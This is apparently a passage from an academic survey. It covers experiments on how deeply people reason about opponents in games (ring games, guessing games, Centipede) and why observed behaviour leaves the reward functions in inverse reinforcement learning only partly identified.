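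Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, doubt that *c* is a fixed number, so they varied the stakes as well as the opponent. In their model, people act as if they compare the value of each further step of reasoning with the mental effort it takes, and stop when the next step is not worth the effort. If successive steps take 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of effort, a player who values each step at 3 units stops after two steps, and one who values each step at 5 stops after three.

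Their test used a game in which two players each name a whole number from 11 to 20 and receive that many tokens. A player who names exactly one less than the opponent gets a bonus of at least 20 tokens, and if the numbers match, both get an extra 10. If the anchor is 20, a level-1 player names 19, a level-2 player names 18, and so on down to 11. A larger bonus doesn't change the best response at any level, so if it leads people to name lower numbers, they are probably reasoning through more steps.

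Alaoui and Penta varied the opponent by dividing subjects according to field of study or score on a test of strategic skill. But a mathematics student facing a humanities student might wonder whether the opponent expects to face a mathematician and is thinking harder as a result. To avoid this, subjects in some treatments played against choices that members of the other group had made against each other.

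Subjects behaved as if they took more steps when the bonus was larger and when they thought the opponent was more sophisticated. An observed level is therefore evidence about *c* only at the stakes offered. Raising the stakes does not by itself separate the two limits, because if the opponent's bonus also rises, a player may expect the opponent to think harder, which would raise *b* along with *c*.

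### Letting an opponent see the other moves

Jin relaxed players' beliefs about their opponents' reasoning ability without telling them that the opponent was clever. The experiment used ring games, in which each player's payoff depends on the next player's action and the last player has a dominant action.

Three players, Ann, Bob and Charlie, form a chain with Charlie last. When everyone moves at once, Bob has to predict Charlie's move, and Ann has to predict Bob's. If Ann chooses well when she plays in Charlie's or Bob's position but not in her own, she is level 2. She may be unable to trace the chain all the way to Charlie, or she may doubt that Bob will take Charlie's move into account.

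If Bob moves after seeing what Charlie did, Ann no longer has to trust him to predict anything. She only has to believe that he will respond sensibly to what he sees, which a level-2 player believes. But she must still work out Charlie's best response, Bob's and her own. If she still chooses badly, Jin concludes that she has reached the limit of her ability.

In the experiment, 184 Berkeley undergraduates each made 24 decisions in four-player versions of these games, with no feedback until the end. Jin could analyse the decisions of 179 of the students. The effect of the design is already visible in the share of subjects who chose the action that survives repeated elimination of dominated actions. Each row gives the range over two games.

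| Decision | Best responses to work out | Order of rationality needed | Share choosing that action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 2, all move at once | 3 | 3 | 54–56% |
| Player 2, Player 3 moves last | 3 | 2 | 65–71% |
| Player 3, all move at once | 2 | 2 | 78–79% |

More people succeed in the second row than in the first, where the task demands more of their beliefs about others but the same amount of working out. Success rises again in the third row, which differs from the second only in requiring less working out. The payoffs also differ between the first two rows, so that comparison isn't perfectly clean, but the results suggest that both limited ability and low expectations of others kept people from succeeding.

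Jin then classified individuals. Of the 50 who behaved at level 2 when everyone moved at once, 21 were ability-bounded, 21 were belief-driven and 8 were neither. Of the 39 at level 3, 20 were ability-bounded, 15 were belief-driven and 4 were neither. In the abstract, Jin gives the ability-bounded share as more than half, which is true of the 77 people who fitted either description (53 percent) but not of all 89 (46 percent).

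A slip or a lucky guess could change a player's label, because the predictions for ability-bounded and belief-driven level-2 players differ in just two of the 20 choices Jin used. The Cognitive Reflection Test, three short puzzles with tempting wrong answers, provides some independent support for the labels. Belief-driven level-2 players did much better on it than ability-bounded ones, though there was no clear difference at level 3.

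"Ability" also has a narrow meaning here. Ann may understand how Bob will react to a move he can see, yet find it hard to imagine what Bob thinks about a move he can't see. Jin's test would classify her as belief-driven. As Jin points out, the number of people classified as ability-bounded is therefore a lower bound on the number who have trouble with "they think that I think" reasoning.

### Doubting that others are rational

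Low expectations of others need not mean a low *b*, since a player may expect others to think hard but to use some method other than best-responding. Friedenberg and Kneeland (2023), in *Is Bounded Reasoning about Rationality Driven by Limited Ability?*, looked for such players.

One design uses pairs of games. Player 2's payoffs are the same in both games of a pair, but the labels on Player 1's actions are swapped, so Player 1's dominant action is *a* in the first game and *d* in the second. If Player 2 is certain that Player 1 is rational, the best replies are *b* in the first game, for a payoff of 16, and *a* in the second, for a payoff of 18. If Player 2 thinks Player 1 chooses without any method, Player 2 has no reason to expect different behaviour in the two games and so makes the same choice in both.

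Friedenberg and Kneeland's example of a player in between thinks there is a 4/5 chance that Player 1 is rational and a 1/5 chance that Player 1 picks whichever action could pay 6, a lucky number. In the first game the lucky action is *c*. Player 2 gets 2 from *b* and 20 from *d* if Player 1 plays *c*, and gets 14 from *d* if Player 1 plays *a*. The expected payoffs are

*b*: 0.8 × 16 + 0.2 × 2 = 13.2

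*d*: 0.8 × 14 + 0.2 × 20 = 15.2

so Player 2 chooses *d*. In the second game *a* is still best.

Someone who plays *d* and then *a* has an order of rationality of only 1, because a player certain of Player 1's rationality would have started with *b*. But this person has studied Player 1's payoffs in both games and followed the change of labels. Friedenberg and Kneeland say this person has a strategic bound of 2 and a rationality bound of 1. The rationality bound is the player's order of rationality, and the strategic bound is a similar count of how far the player reasons about others having *some* method. If the strategic bound is higher, lack of ability can't be what limited the rationality bound.

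In the experiment, 295 undergraduates at University College London played four-player versions online, taking every position in both games of a pair. Friedenberg and Kneeland could classify 267 of them. About half had a rationality bound of 1, but about half had a strategic bound of 4, the highest the games could detect. The strategic bound was higher than the rationality bound for 159 of the 267, or 60 percent.

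Friedenberg and Kneeland found that 66 of 91 people with a rationality bound of 2 or 3 (73 percent) had a higher strategic bound. This looks hard to reconcile with Jin's finding that only 36 of 89 people at levels 2 and 3 (40 percent) were belief-driven. The results probably differ partly because Jin's subjects had to find the right action to show spare ability, while Friedenberg and Kneeland's subjects often only had to choose different actions in the two games.

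Careless players also tend to choose different actions. Someone who chooses sensibly as Players 1 and 2 but slips once as Player 4 could end up with a strategic bound of 4. Friedenberg and Kneeland anticipated this and gave about half of the subjects a second version that changed only Player 1's payoffs. Slips in the other positions should not depend on those payoffs, but the pattern of choices differed between the versions. Slips therefore can't fully explain the choices, though they may account for some of the 159. Friedenberg and Kneeland call their estimate conservative, which is fair with regard to beliefs, but they assume that people chose deliberately.

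These people may have been right to doubt the others. Among players with a strategic bound of 4, those who acted as if everyone was rational could expect to earn £13.31 on average, given how the other subjects actually played, while those with a lower rationality bound could expect £14.61. So a player who can reason all the way to the end may earn more by not acting on that reasoning.

### Computer opponents

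Chen and colleagues tried to fix subjects' expectations by replacing their opponents with computers. They told subjects that the computers tried to earn as much as possible, believed that every participant would do the same, and believed that every participant believed this about the computers. A player who accepts all this should treat *b* as at least 3, so the observed level should equal *c*, up to a maximum of 4.

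For comparison, the same subjects also played against choices that other people had made in the computer condition. In both conditions, subjects' choices affected only their own earnings, which removed any motive to be kind or fair. The 293 subjects, students at National Taiwan University, played ring games and two-person guessing games in both conditions. In this version of the guessing game, a player earns more the closer their guess is to *p* times the opponent's guess, and in equilibrium both players guess 1, the lowest number allowed.

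Chen and colleagues measured order of rationality by counting how many rounds of elimination a person's choices survived, and assigned each person the lowest order they showed in any game.

| Order of rationality | Against computers | Against human choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44 | 44 |
| 1 | 149 | 173 |
| 2 | 34 | 47 |
| 3 | 14 | 9 |
| 4 or more | 52 | 20 |

More people reached the top order against computers, so some of them had been playing below their ability because they expected little of other people. But even against computers, 227 of the 293 were at order 2 or below, and Chen and colleagues conclude that most people can reason only to a fairly low order.

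That conclusion depends on the computers raising *b* without changing *c*. If so, no subject should show a lower order against computers than against people, but 44 did. Some of this must be error, since people make mistakes in both conditions, but there are also reasons to think *c* may have changed.

The instructions might have taught subjects how to play. Chen and colleagues didn't tell subjects what the computers would choose, because that would have given away the answer. But they acknowledge that describing the computers' reasoning in layers may give subjects the idea of crossing out dominated actions, or may confuse them. They suggest giving the same instructions to subjects who then play against humans, to see how much the wording matters.

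In all three of Chen and colleagues' guessing games, the share of people guessing exactly 1 was 13 to 16 percentage points higher against computers. When they excluded those guesses, they found no significant difference between the two conditions. If playing against computers had only raised people's expectations of their opponents, some people with a *c* of 2 or 3 should also have moved up a step or two. Chen and colleagues interpret the increase in guesses of 1 as people using their full capacity, but the results would look much the same if the instructions had given some people the idea of continuing the reasoning to the end.

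Players' effort could also change with the opponent. In Alaoui and Penta's model, the value of another step of reasoning depends only on the game's payoffs, so a new opponent doesn't change *c*. But a fifth step is useless against someone who will stop after one, and it may help against a computer that reasons further. People who notice this might think harder against computers. Others might give up, as Chen and colleagues suggest could happen in a game like Go, where a computer seems unbeatable.

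The min(*c*, *b* + 1) formula assumes that people who expect a stronger opponent still use every step they have. Chen and colleagues argue that this is reasonable for their measure, because someone capable of two steps knows that a fully rational computer will at least avoid dominated actions, and can respond to that. People also seem to play it safe once they run out of steps. In positions beyond their reach, 42.5 percent of those at order 2 in the ring games chose the action with the best worst-case payoff when they faced computers, compared with 24.4 percent when they faced human choices. Such caution doesn't affect an order based on elimination, but it could mislead an experimenter who fits levels from a fixed anchor.

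So computer opponents probably do bring observed depth closer to *c*. But reading those instructions may change *c*, so the same person may have had a different limit when playing against people.

### Whether depth is a stable trait

If *c* is a lasting characteristic of a person, it should affect how they play in more than one game. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015) compared people's levels in undercutting games and two-person guessing games. According to Chen and colleagues, only 27.3 percent had the same level in both. They also cite work by Cerigioni and colleagues, in which the correlation between depth in ring games and in guessing games was just 0.10.

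Neither study controlled what people expected of their opponents, so *b* may have varied from game to game while *c* stayed the same. Chen and colleagues' design can test this explanation. When playing against computers, 38.2 percent of their subjects had the same order in the ring games and the guessing games, and the researchers conclude that strategic ability may be a stable trait.

The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. Against human choices, the figure was higher still, at 41.3 percent. The case for stability rests on how many matches would occur by chance:

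| Opponents | Same order in both games | Expected if the two were unrelated | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers | 38.2% | 32.8% | 0.058 |
| Human choices | 41.3% | 40.3% | 0.768 |

Chance matches are more common against human choices because more people are at order 1. Computers therefore produced about five percentage points more agreement than chance, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The contrast with Georganas and colleagues' 27.3 percent is also weak evidence about computers, since the games and the method of classification were different too.

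The agreement is also concentrated at the two ends of the scale. When people played against computers, 52 of the 74 at order 4 in the ring games were also at order 4 in the guessing games, and 54 of the 119 at order 1 stayed at order 1. But only 5 of the 73 at order 2 stayed at order 2, and none of the 25 at order 3 stayed at order 3. The ability to solve this sort of game completely seems to carry over, but there is little sign that anyone is a "two-step thinker" across different games.

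A weaker form of stability requires only that people who reason further than others in one game also do so in another. Chen and colleagues report that this also held better against computers than against human choices, whichever condition people played first. Orders measured against computers were also somewhat more closely related to scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test. In the guessing games, each extra correct answer on the test was associated with an order 0.57 higher against computers and 0.46 higher against human choices. Together, the cognitive tests still explained less than a fifth of the variation between people.

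### Sequential games

Jin's sequential games are simpler than most because the player who moves last has nothing left to predict. In most sequential games, a player who sees a move must decide what it reveals about the person who made it and predict what that person will do next. *The implications of finite-order reasoning* (Brandenburger, Danieli and Friedenberg, 2021) shows that this makes depth of reasoning much harder to infer.

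In their main example, Ann first chooses between Out, which ends the game and gives her a payoff of 3, and In, which leads to a second game with Bob. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Bob plays L | Bob plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Ann plays U | 4, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Ann plays D | 0, 0 | 2, 4 |

In the usual analysis, Ann would never go In and then play D, because that earns her at most 2 and Out would have earned her 3. If she goes In, Bob should therefore expect U and play L. Ann should foresee this, go In and collect 4. If Ann chooses Out, she seems not to have followed this argument, so an analyst might conclude that her order of rationality is at most 2.

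But suppose everyone understands that Bob is "tough" and always plays R in games like this. Ann then expects at most 2 from going In, so Out is her best choice. Bob can be rational and still always play R. Because everyone knows he plays R, a rational Ann would not go In. If she goes In anyway, he can no longer think of her as rational, so he may expect her to play D, and R is his best reply to D. Ann can carry this reasoning to any order and still choose Out.

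Bob's reasoning here follows a principle called strong belief, under which a player believes that the other is rational until a move contradicts this. Whether a move does so depends on what beliefs the players think Ann could reasonably hold. If she could hold any belief, going In is a sign that she expects L, but if she could only believe that Bob is tough, going In is a mistake.

This problem doesn't arise when players move simultaneously, because ruling out some beliefs in advance can only shrink the set of actions that a player of a given order might take. A choice therefore still reveals the player's maximum order. In a sequential game, ruling out beliefs can change how a player interprets a surprise and make new actions reasonable, so a choice may not reveal even that.

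The Centipede game is a striking case, because experimenters often treat it as a direct measure of depth. Two players take turns to stop or continue. Here is a version with three moves:

| Where the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at once | 1 | 0 |
| Bob stops | 0 | 3 |
| Ann stops at her second move | 3 | 2 |
| Nobody stops | 2 | 5 |

If we work backwards, Ann would stop at her second move, so Bob should stop before that, and Ann should therefore stop at once. A player who continues may have limited depth of reasoning, or may reason deeply but expect the other player to continue.

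This is correct for Ann. She gains from continuing only if Bob might continue too. But if continuing could be rational for her, Bob will still think she is rational after he sees her continue. He will then expect her to stop next time, so he will stop first. If Ann reasons this far, she stops at once, so continuing shows that her order is at most 2.

Bob's choice to continue doesn't show a limit on his reasoning. Suppose everyone expects him to stop, so Ann would be irrational to continue. If she continues anyway, Bob has to abandon his belief that she is rational. He may then expect her to continue again, which would give him 5, so he continues too. He could do this with any order of rationality. Brandenburger and his co-authors prove that in versions of the game where Ann has the last move, nothing Bob does can reveal a limit on his reasoning.

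How the experimenter records choices can also matter. Suppose Ann and Bob play a Prisoner's Dilemma three times, with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier. If Ann cooperates in the second round, the standard elimination argument puts her order at 1. But her order could be higher, because Bob's first move may have surprised her so much that she stopped believing he was rational. If the experimenter instead asks for her complete plan, and she would cooperate in the second round whatever Bob did in the first, her order is at most 1. Bob's two possible first moves can't both surprise her, so if her order were higher, she would still believe he was rational after the move she expected, and would defect.

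## Why behaviour does not fix the reward function

Experimenters who infer depth of reasoning from play usually assume they know what each outcome is worth to the player. In inverse reinforcement learning, the analyst instead assumes a planner, the rule that turns a reward function into behaviour, and looks for a reward function that would make this planner produce the player's behaviour. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published application they know of, which used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer travellers' route preferences.

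In the simplest case, the player acts alone, with no opponent to reason about, and the analyst knows the planner exactly, including its depth. Even then, unlimited data from one environment do not determine the reward function.

The usual setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the player is in some state *s* and picks an action *a*. The action brings a reward *r*(*s*, *a*) and sets the probabilities of the next state. A discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1 measures how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, so the player tries to maximise the expected total

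*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The value of a state is the expected total reward from that state onwards.

### Ng and Russell's condition

According to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the first paper to introduce the problem formally was by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000. They assumed a player who makes no errors and a reward that depends only on the state. Write *a*\* for whichever action the player takes in a given state. A reward function explains the policy if, for every other action *a* and in every state,

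(P\* − Pₐ)(I − *γ*P\*)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R is the list of rewards, one per state. P\* is a table whose row for each state gives the probabilities of each next state after *a*\*. Pₐ is the same table for action *a*, and I is the table in which every state leads to itself. The middle term equals the sum I + *γ*P\* + *γ*²P\*² + …, so multiplying it by R gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward the player collects from there by continuing to take *a*\*. The first term compares the average value of the next state after *a*\* with the average after *a*. The current reward drops out because it is the same whichever action the player takes.

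A reward function R fits a player's behaviour if the player's action leads to states at least as good, on average, as any alternative would. If R is zero everywhere, every value is zero and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, so the all-zero reward fits any policy in any environment. Any constant reward does too, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, because a player who gets the same amount whatever happens has no reason to prefer one action to another.

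Suppose a player chooses each day whether to be in town A or town B tomorrow, and always chooses A. Someone in A today collects R(A), someone in B collects R(B), and both are in A from tomorrow on. The values of the two towns therefore differ by R(A) − R(B), so always choosing A is optimal exactly when R(A) ≥ R(B), and that inequality is all we could learn about the rewards from watching this player, even for years.

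Ng and Russell proposed choosing, from all the rewards compatible with the player's behaviour, the one that most clearly separates the player's policy from the alternatives. This rules out the zero reward, but nothing in the player's behaviour suggests that the true reward is the one that separates them most.

### Scale, constants and shaping

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number never changes which policy is best. With logit response it does change how often the player errs, but dividing the precision *λ* by the same number cancels this, as it does in games. Suppose a player chooses Left 73 percent of the time and Right 27 percent. Under the logit formula, *λ* times the gap in reward equals the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is about 1. A precision of 1 and a gap of 1 therefore fit the data as well as a precision of 0.1 and a gap of 10.

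Analysts often set *λ* to 1, which amounts to choosing a unit, but this makes comparisons between people ambiguous. If one person's estimated reward gap is twice another's, that person may care twice as much about the difference or may be twice as careful in choosing.

The formula also does not specify what the randomness represents. Rawat and Rust explain that in economic models, each person always takes the best action but has passing tastes that the analyst can't see. Some machine learning models treat the randomness as error, and others treat it as a preference for varied behaviour.

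Adding a constant to every reward does not change which behaviour is best if the task goes on forever or always lasts equally long. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on route choice, warns that it can change the best behaviour if the player can affect when the task ends. For example, a commuter who loses 1 for every minute of travel takes the shortest route home. If 2 is added to the reward for every minute, the commuter gains 1 per minute and would do better never to arrive.

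A less obvious change to the reward is potential shaping, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. Give every state a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and add

*γ*Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward at each step. The player gets a bonus for entering a state with a high potential and pays it back on leaving. Over a whole path, the bonus for entering each state cancels against the charge for leaving it, and all that remains is −Φ(starting state). Every policy's total changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. If the task ends, the potential of the final state must be zero, or some of the bonus would never be paid back.

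Suppose Left gives a reward of 1 and then 0, Right gives 0 both times, and there is no discounting. Giving the halfway point of the Right route a potential of 5 adds 5 to the first reward on Right and subtracts 5 from the second. The table also includes a third reward function, which multiplies the original rewards by 10.

| Reward | Left pays | Right pays | Error-free choice, no discounting | Share choosing Left at *λ* = 1, no discounting | Better choice at *γ* = 0.5 |
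|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1, then 0 | 0, then 0 | Left | 73% | Left |
| Shaped | 1, then 0 | 5, then −5 | Left | 73% | Right |
| Scaled | 10, then 0 | 0, then 0 | Left | Over 99.9% | Left |

Without discounting, Right is worth 0 under both the plain and the shaped reward, so no number of observed choices could distinguish the two rewards. At a discount factor of 0.5, the shaped reward makes Right worth 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which is more than the 1 from Left. An analyst who settled on the shaped reward would therefore wrongly predict that a less patient player would choose Right.

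Changing the environment can cause the same mistake. Suppose the Right route now breaks off half the time before the second payment. If the shaped reward pays 5 for choosing Right, then Right is worth 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 on average, even without discounting. If it instead pays the 5 at the halfway point, and any break comes before that point, the player receives both payments or neither, so Right is still worth 0.

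Two results about reward shaping appear to conflict because they define the reward differently. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the best policies in every environment with the same discount factor, while Rawat and Rust say that shaped rewards lead to different behaviour once the transitions change. In the 1999 proof, the shaping bonus depends on the state the player actually reaches. Rawat and Rust write the reward as a function of the current state and action alone, so the bonus is an average based on the old environment's transition probabilities, and it is wrong when those probabilities change.

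For a logit player who takes their own future randomness into account, Cao and colleagues describe every reward that fits. If *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the player takes action *a* in state *s*, the compatible rewards are

*r*(*s*, *a*) = log *π*(*a* | *s*) / *λ* + *v*(*s*) − *γ* × expected *v*(next state)

for any function *v* at all. Whichever *v* the analyst picks turns out to be the value function for that reward. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 40 rewards to find. The choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so behaviour supplies only 30 independent numbers, and 10 remain free, one for each state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to tasks with continuous states and actions. Economists had got there earlier: *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives part of the credit to work by Magnac and Thesmar in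 2002.

The simplest choice is to set *v* to zero everywhere, which makes the reward the logarithm of the player's own choice probabilities. This reward fits the behaviour perfectly, but it describes someone who never looks ahead. For example, if a student studies most evenings because of an exam, this reward implies that the student simply likes studying and would study just as much if the university cancelled the exam.

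### When the ambiguity matters

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general way to tell whether an ambiguity is a problem. Reward functions that would produce the same data form a class, and even unlimited data reveal only the class. The data are good enough for a given use, such as computing the best policy, if all the reward functions in each class give the same answer for that use.

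In the Left and Right example, error-free choices without discounting fit all three rewards equally well. Logit choices at a known precision distinguish the scaled reward from the other two, but do not distinguish the plain reward from the shaped one. The best choice without discounting is the same under both, but the best choice at *γ* = 0.5 is different, so an analyst cannot determine it from these choices.

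Skalse and colleagues prove that the behaviour of a player who makes no errors determines only which actions are best in each state, even if the analyst sees the player choose every action that ties for best. The analyst can give the states any values, choose rewards that make the best actions achieve those values, and let every other action fall short by any amount. Logit behaviour at a known precision also reveals the size of each shortfall, because the player chooses actions with smaller shortfalls more often. It determines the reward up to potential shaping and, if rewards can depend on the next state, one further change.

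A player who makes mistakes can reveal more about their reward function than one who doesn't, but only if the analyst is right about how the mistakes arise. Haile and colleagues proved that quantal response equilibrium, a standard model of play with mistakes, can fit any pattern of play in a single game if the errors are unrestricted.

The further change, which Skalse and colleagues call redistribution, alters the rewards for an action's possible outcomes but keeps their average the same. Suppose an action leads to heads or tails with equal probability. A reward of 5 either way has the same average as 1,005 for heads and −995 for tails, so a player who cares only about the average will behave the same under both. If heads becomes 90 percent likely, the first reward still averages 5 but the second averages 805, and other numbers could make the second average any value.

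Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. Wherever an action's consequences differ between the old environment and the new one, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can give that action any average reward in the new one. This result requires rewards that can vary with the next state. If rewards depend only on the current state and action, redistribution is impossible, but shaping is still possible.

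Behaviour can still answer some questions without identifying the reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that logit behaviour determines how much better one policy is than another, provided that the transitions and discount factor stay the same. Switching from one compatible reward to another changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so the differences between policies stay the same. Even the reward made from the logarithms of the choice probabilities gives the right differences. It would correctly compare two study timetables for the student, as long as the exam went ahead.

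Skalse and Abate make a similar distinction based on the analyst's purpose. An analyst who wants a machine to imitate someone may not need the inferred reward to match what the person really wants, but an analyst who wants to find out what the person wants does.

### Watching the player in several environments

Different discount factors separated the plain reward from the shaped one, so observing play under more than one may help identify the reward function. Let *X* be Left's advantage in the first payment and *Y* its advantage in the second. Left's total advantage is *X* + *Y* without discounting and *X* + *Y*/2 at *γ* = 0.5.

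A player with the plain reward and a precision of 1 picks Left 73 percent of the time, both without discounting and at *γ* = 0.5. Both gaps are 1, so *X* = 1 and *Y* = 0. A player with the shaped reward and the same precision picks Left 73 percent of the time without discounting but only 18 percent at *γ* = 0.5. The gaps are 1 and −1.5, so *X* = −4 and *Y* = 5. For each player, solving the two equations gives the true differences between the routes. A payment that comes on both routes still does not affect the choices.

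Cao and colleagues prove a general version for two logit players who have the same reward function but different discount factors or transition probabilities. If these differ enough, only one reward function fits both players, apart from an added constant.

*Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) helps explain when two environments are "different enough". In each environment, the analyst cannot distinguish the true reward from a family of shaped versions of it. If the same altered reward belongs to both families, it fits the behaviour of both players and the ambiguity remains.

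In the two-town example, let the reward depend on the trip as well as the town, and suppose shaping gives town B a potential of *x* and town A a potential of 0. This adds *γx* to the reward for going from A to B and subtracts *x* from the reward for going from B to A. The same altered reward can fit players with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 only if both changes are the same for each player. The trip from B to A requires the same *x* for both, and the trip from A to B then requires 0.5*x* = 0.9*x*, so *x* must be 0.

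Cao and colleagues' condition is hard to check in larger problems. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the check to a routine calculation. The unknowns are the value of each state to each of the two players, so a problem with *n* states has 2*n* unknowns. The analyst stacks the equations that link these values to the two players' behaviour and computes the rank of the resulting matrix, which is the number of independent equations. The reward is identified up to a constant exactly when the rank is 2*n* − 1, one less than the number of unknowns, because behaviour cannot reveal the constant.

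The test is even simpler if only the discount factor differs, because the actions then need only differ enough in where they lead. They do in the two towns example, where each action leads to a different place.

#### When more environments do not help

Rolland and colleagues also found a common case in which adding environments never identifies the reward function. It arises when part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of the player's actions. A farmer who gets an extra reward of 10 on every rainy day, regardless of what they plant, will plant the same crops as one who doesn't, so their choices won't reveal the bonus, however many farmers and climates we observe.

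This ambiguity does not affect predictions of what farmers plant, because the bonus does not change planting anywhere. It would matter if farmers could choose which climate to live in. Rolland and colleagues therefore also study the more modest question of when a reward that fits the observed players is good enough to produce the best policy in a new environment.

Some environments also reveal more about a reward than others. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two small grids with the same kinds of square arranged differently. Even unlimited feedback from one grid leaves a larger set of possible rewards than feedback from the other, and a reward learned there may fail when the layout changes. In games, the opponent is part of the environment. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi show in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) that unlimited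 play against one fixed strategy can leave a player's reward too uncertain for anyone to plan against that player. They therefore actively choose the strategies the player faces.

#### Small differences and unknown discount factors

The estimate can be poor even when the rank test is passed. Cao and colleagues note that their equations can be very sensitive to errors in the estimated policies. In the Left and Right example, 500 choices from each of two players with the plain reward would give a typical error of about 0.1 in each gap. The resulting error in *Y* is about 0.3 with discount factors of 1 and 0.5, but about 14 with 0.9 and 0.89, which makes the second estimate useless even though *Y* is identified.

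The analyst must also know both discount factors. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2024) report that more reward functions fit the data when the discount factors are unknown. Their algorithms find a shared reward function and individual discount factors that reproduce each player's behaviour. Rawat and Rust say this work shows that both the reward function and the discount factors can be identified from such data. Yao and colleagues claim less in their own summary, since an algorithm can reproduce behaviour without finding the true values.

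Precision causes a similar problem. If *λ* is unknown but the same for both players, only the scale of the reward is undetermined. If *λ* can differ between them, the ratio of *X* to *Y* is also undetermined. Suppose both players choose Left 73 percent of the time, the first without discounting and the second at *γ* = 0.5. If both have a precision of 1, then *X* = 1 and *Y* = 0. But if the second player's precision is only 0.1, that player's gap is 10, so *X* = 19 and *Y* = −18.

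Most important, the players must share a reward function. A similar assumption, that people bring the same anchor to different games, did badly when Hargreaves Heap and colleagues tested it. Two people who differ in patience may well also want different things, and a person's wants may change when they move to a new environment.

#### Learning from a deadline

Observing a single player in one environment is sometimes enough to identify the reward function. Cao and colleagues, building on work by Kim and others, show this for tasks with a known end, as long as the reward for each action stays the same throughout and the analyst knows the value of the final state.

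Suppose the two-town task lasts two days and nothing afterwards matters. On the last day the player has no future to consider, so the choice probabilities reveal the gaps in immediate reward. On the first day the player also considers which town is the better place to be on the last day. If the immediate rewards do not fully explain the first day's choices, the rest must come from the difference in value between being in one town and the other on the last day. The approaching deadline varies how much the future counts, just as a change in the discount factor would.

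The analyst has to watch many repetitions, since each one has only one last day. The method fails if the reward can change from day to day, because a change in behaviour near the deadline could then result from a change in what the player wants.

### Adding assumptions about the reward

Analysts who cannot observe another environment have to assume something about the reward, for example that it is a weighted sum of a few known features. For a driver, these might be travel time and cost, leaving only two unknown weights. Rolland and colleagues show that the reward is easier to identify with fewer features. But if drivers also care about scenery and the analyst leaves it out, the estimated weights on time and cost may absorb its effect.

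Economists often assume they know the reward for one action in every state. Behaviour leaves one number per state undetermined, and this assumption supplies it. Rawat and Rust describe a study of serialised fiction by Lee and colleagues, in which readers could stop at any point and the researchers set the reward for stopping to zero. This assumes that giving up after a cliffhanger feels no worse than giving up after a dull chapter. If it does feel worse, the model will count some of that displeasure as pleasure in reading on. The model would still fit the readers' choices perfectly, so the fit would not reveal the error, and its predictions about new prices could be wrong.

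In much recent work, the ambiguity remains and one reward is chosen by convention. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a least-squares rule to choose among the compatible rewards. *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) selects one representative from each class of rewards that differ only by shaping, so that an algorithm preparing for several possible rewards does not treat equivalent ones as different. These conventions give the estimator a definite target, but they are not evidence that the target is what the player wants.

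In a few cases the analyst knows the reward and can use behaviour to learn about something else. So far we have assumed, as part of the planner, that the player has correct beliefs about where each action leads. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues that drops this assumption. The researchers set a server's reward to 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and placed some restrictions on the form of the server's beliefs. They could then infer from the direction of the serves how players thought each direction affected their chances of winning.

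## Goals and reasoning limits inferred together

The tennis researchers assumed a reward, and most other work in inverse reinforcement learning assumes a planner. An analyst who knows neither has to infer both from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this is impossible without further assumptions, even if the analyst can predict every choice a person will make.

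### One behaviour, many planners

In their argument, the planner can be any rule, sensible or not. Applying the planner to the reward produces behaviour, and the analyst has to infer both the planner and the reward from that behaviour, which is a bit like recovering two numbers from their product.

An analyst can pair any reward function with a planner that produces the observed behaviour, because a planner may ignore the reward and always return the same policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

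Take the person who always chooses town A over town B. Each row of this table accounts for that perfectly.

| Planner | Reward function | How often the person errs |
|---|---|---|
| Looks ahead and picks the best action | Town A is worth more than town B | Never |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person in fact does, 0 for anything else | Never |
| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person in fact does, 0 for anything else | Always |
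| Follows a fixed habit, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Never |
| Looks ahead and picks the worst action | Town B is worth more than town A | Always |

Almost anyone would choose the top row, but the person's behaviour is no evidence for it over any other row. The choice matters to someone who wants to help, because closing town A would harm the person if the top row is right and benefit them if the bottom row is right. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy the analyst chooses on the person's behalf, there is some reward function under which that policy loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function.

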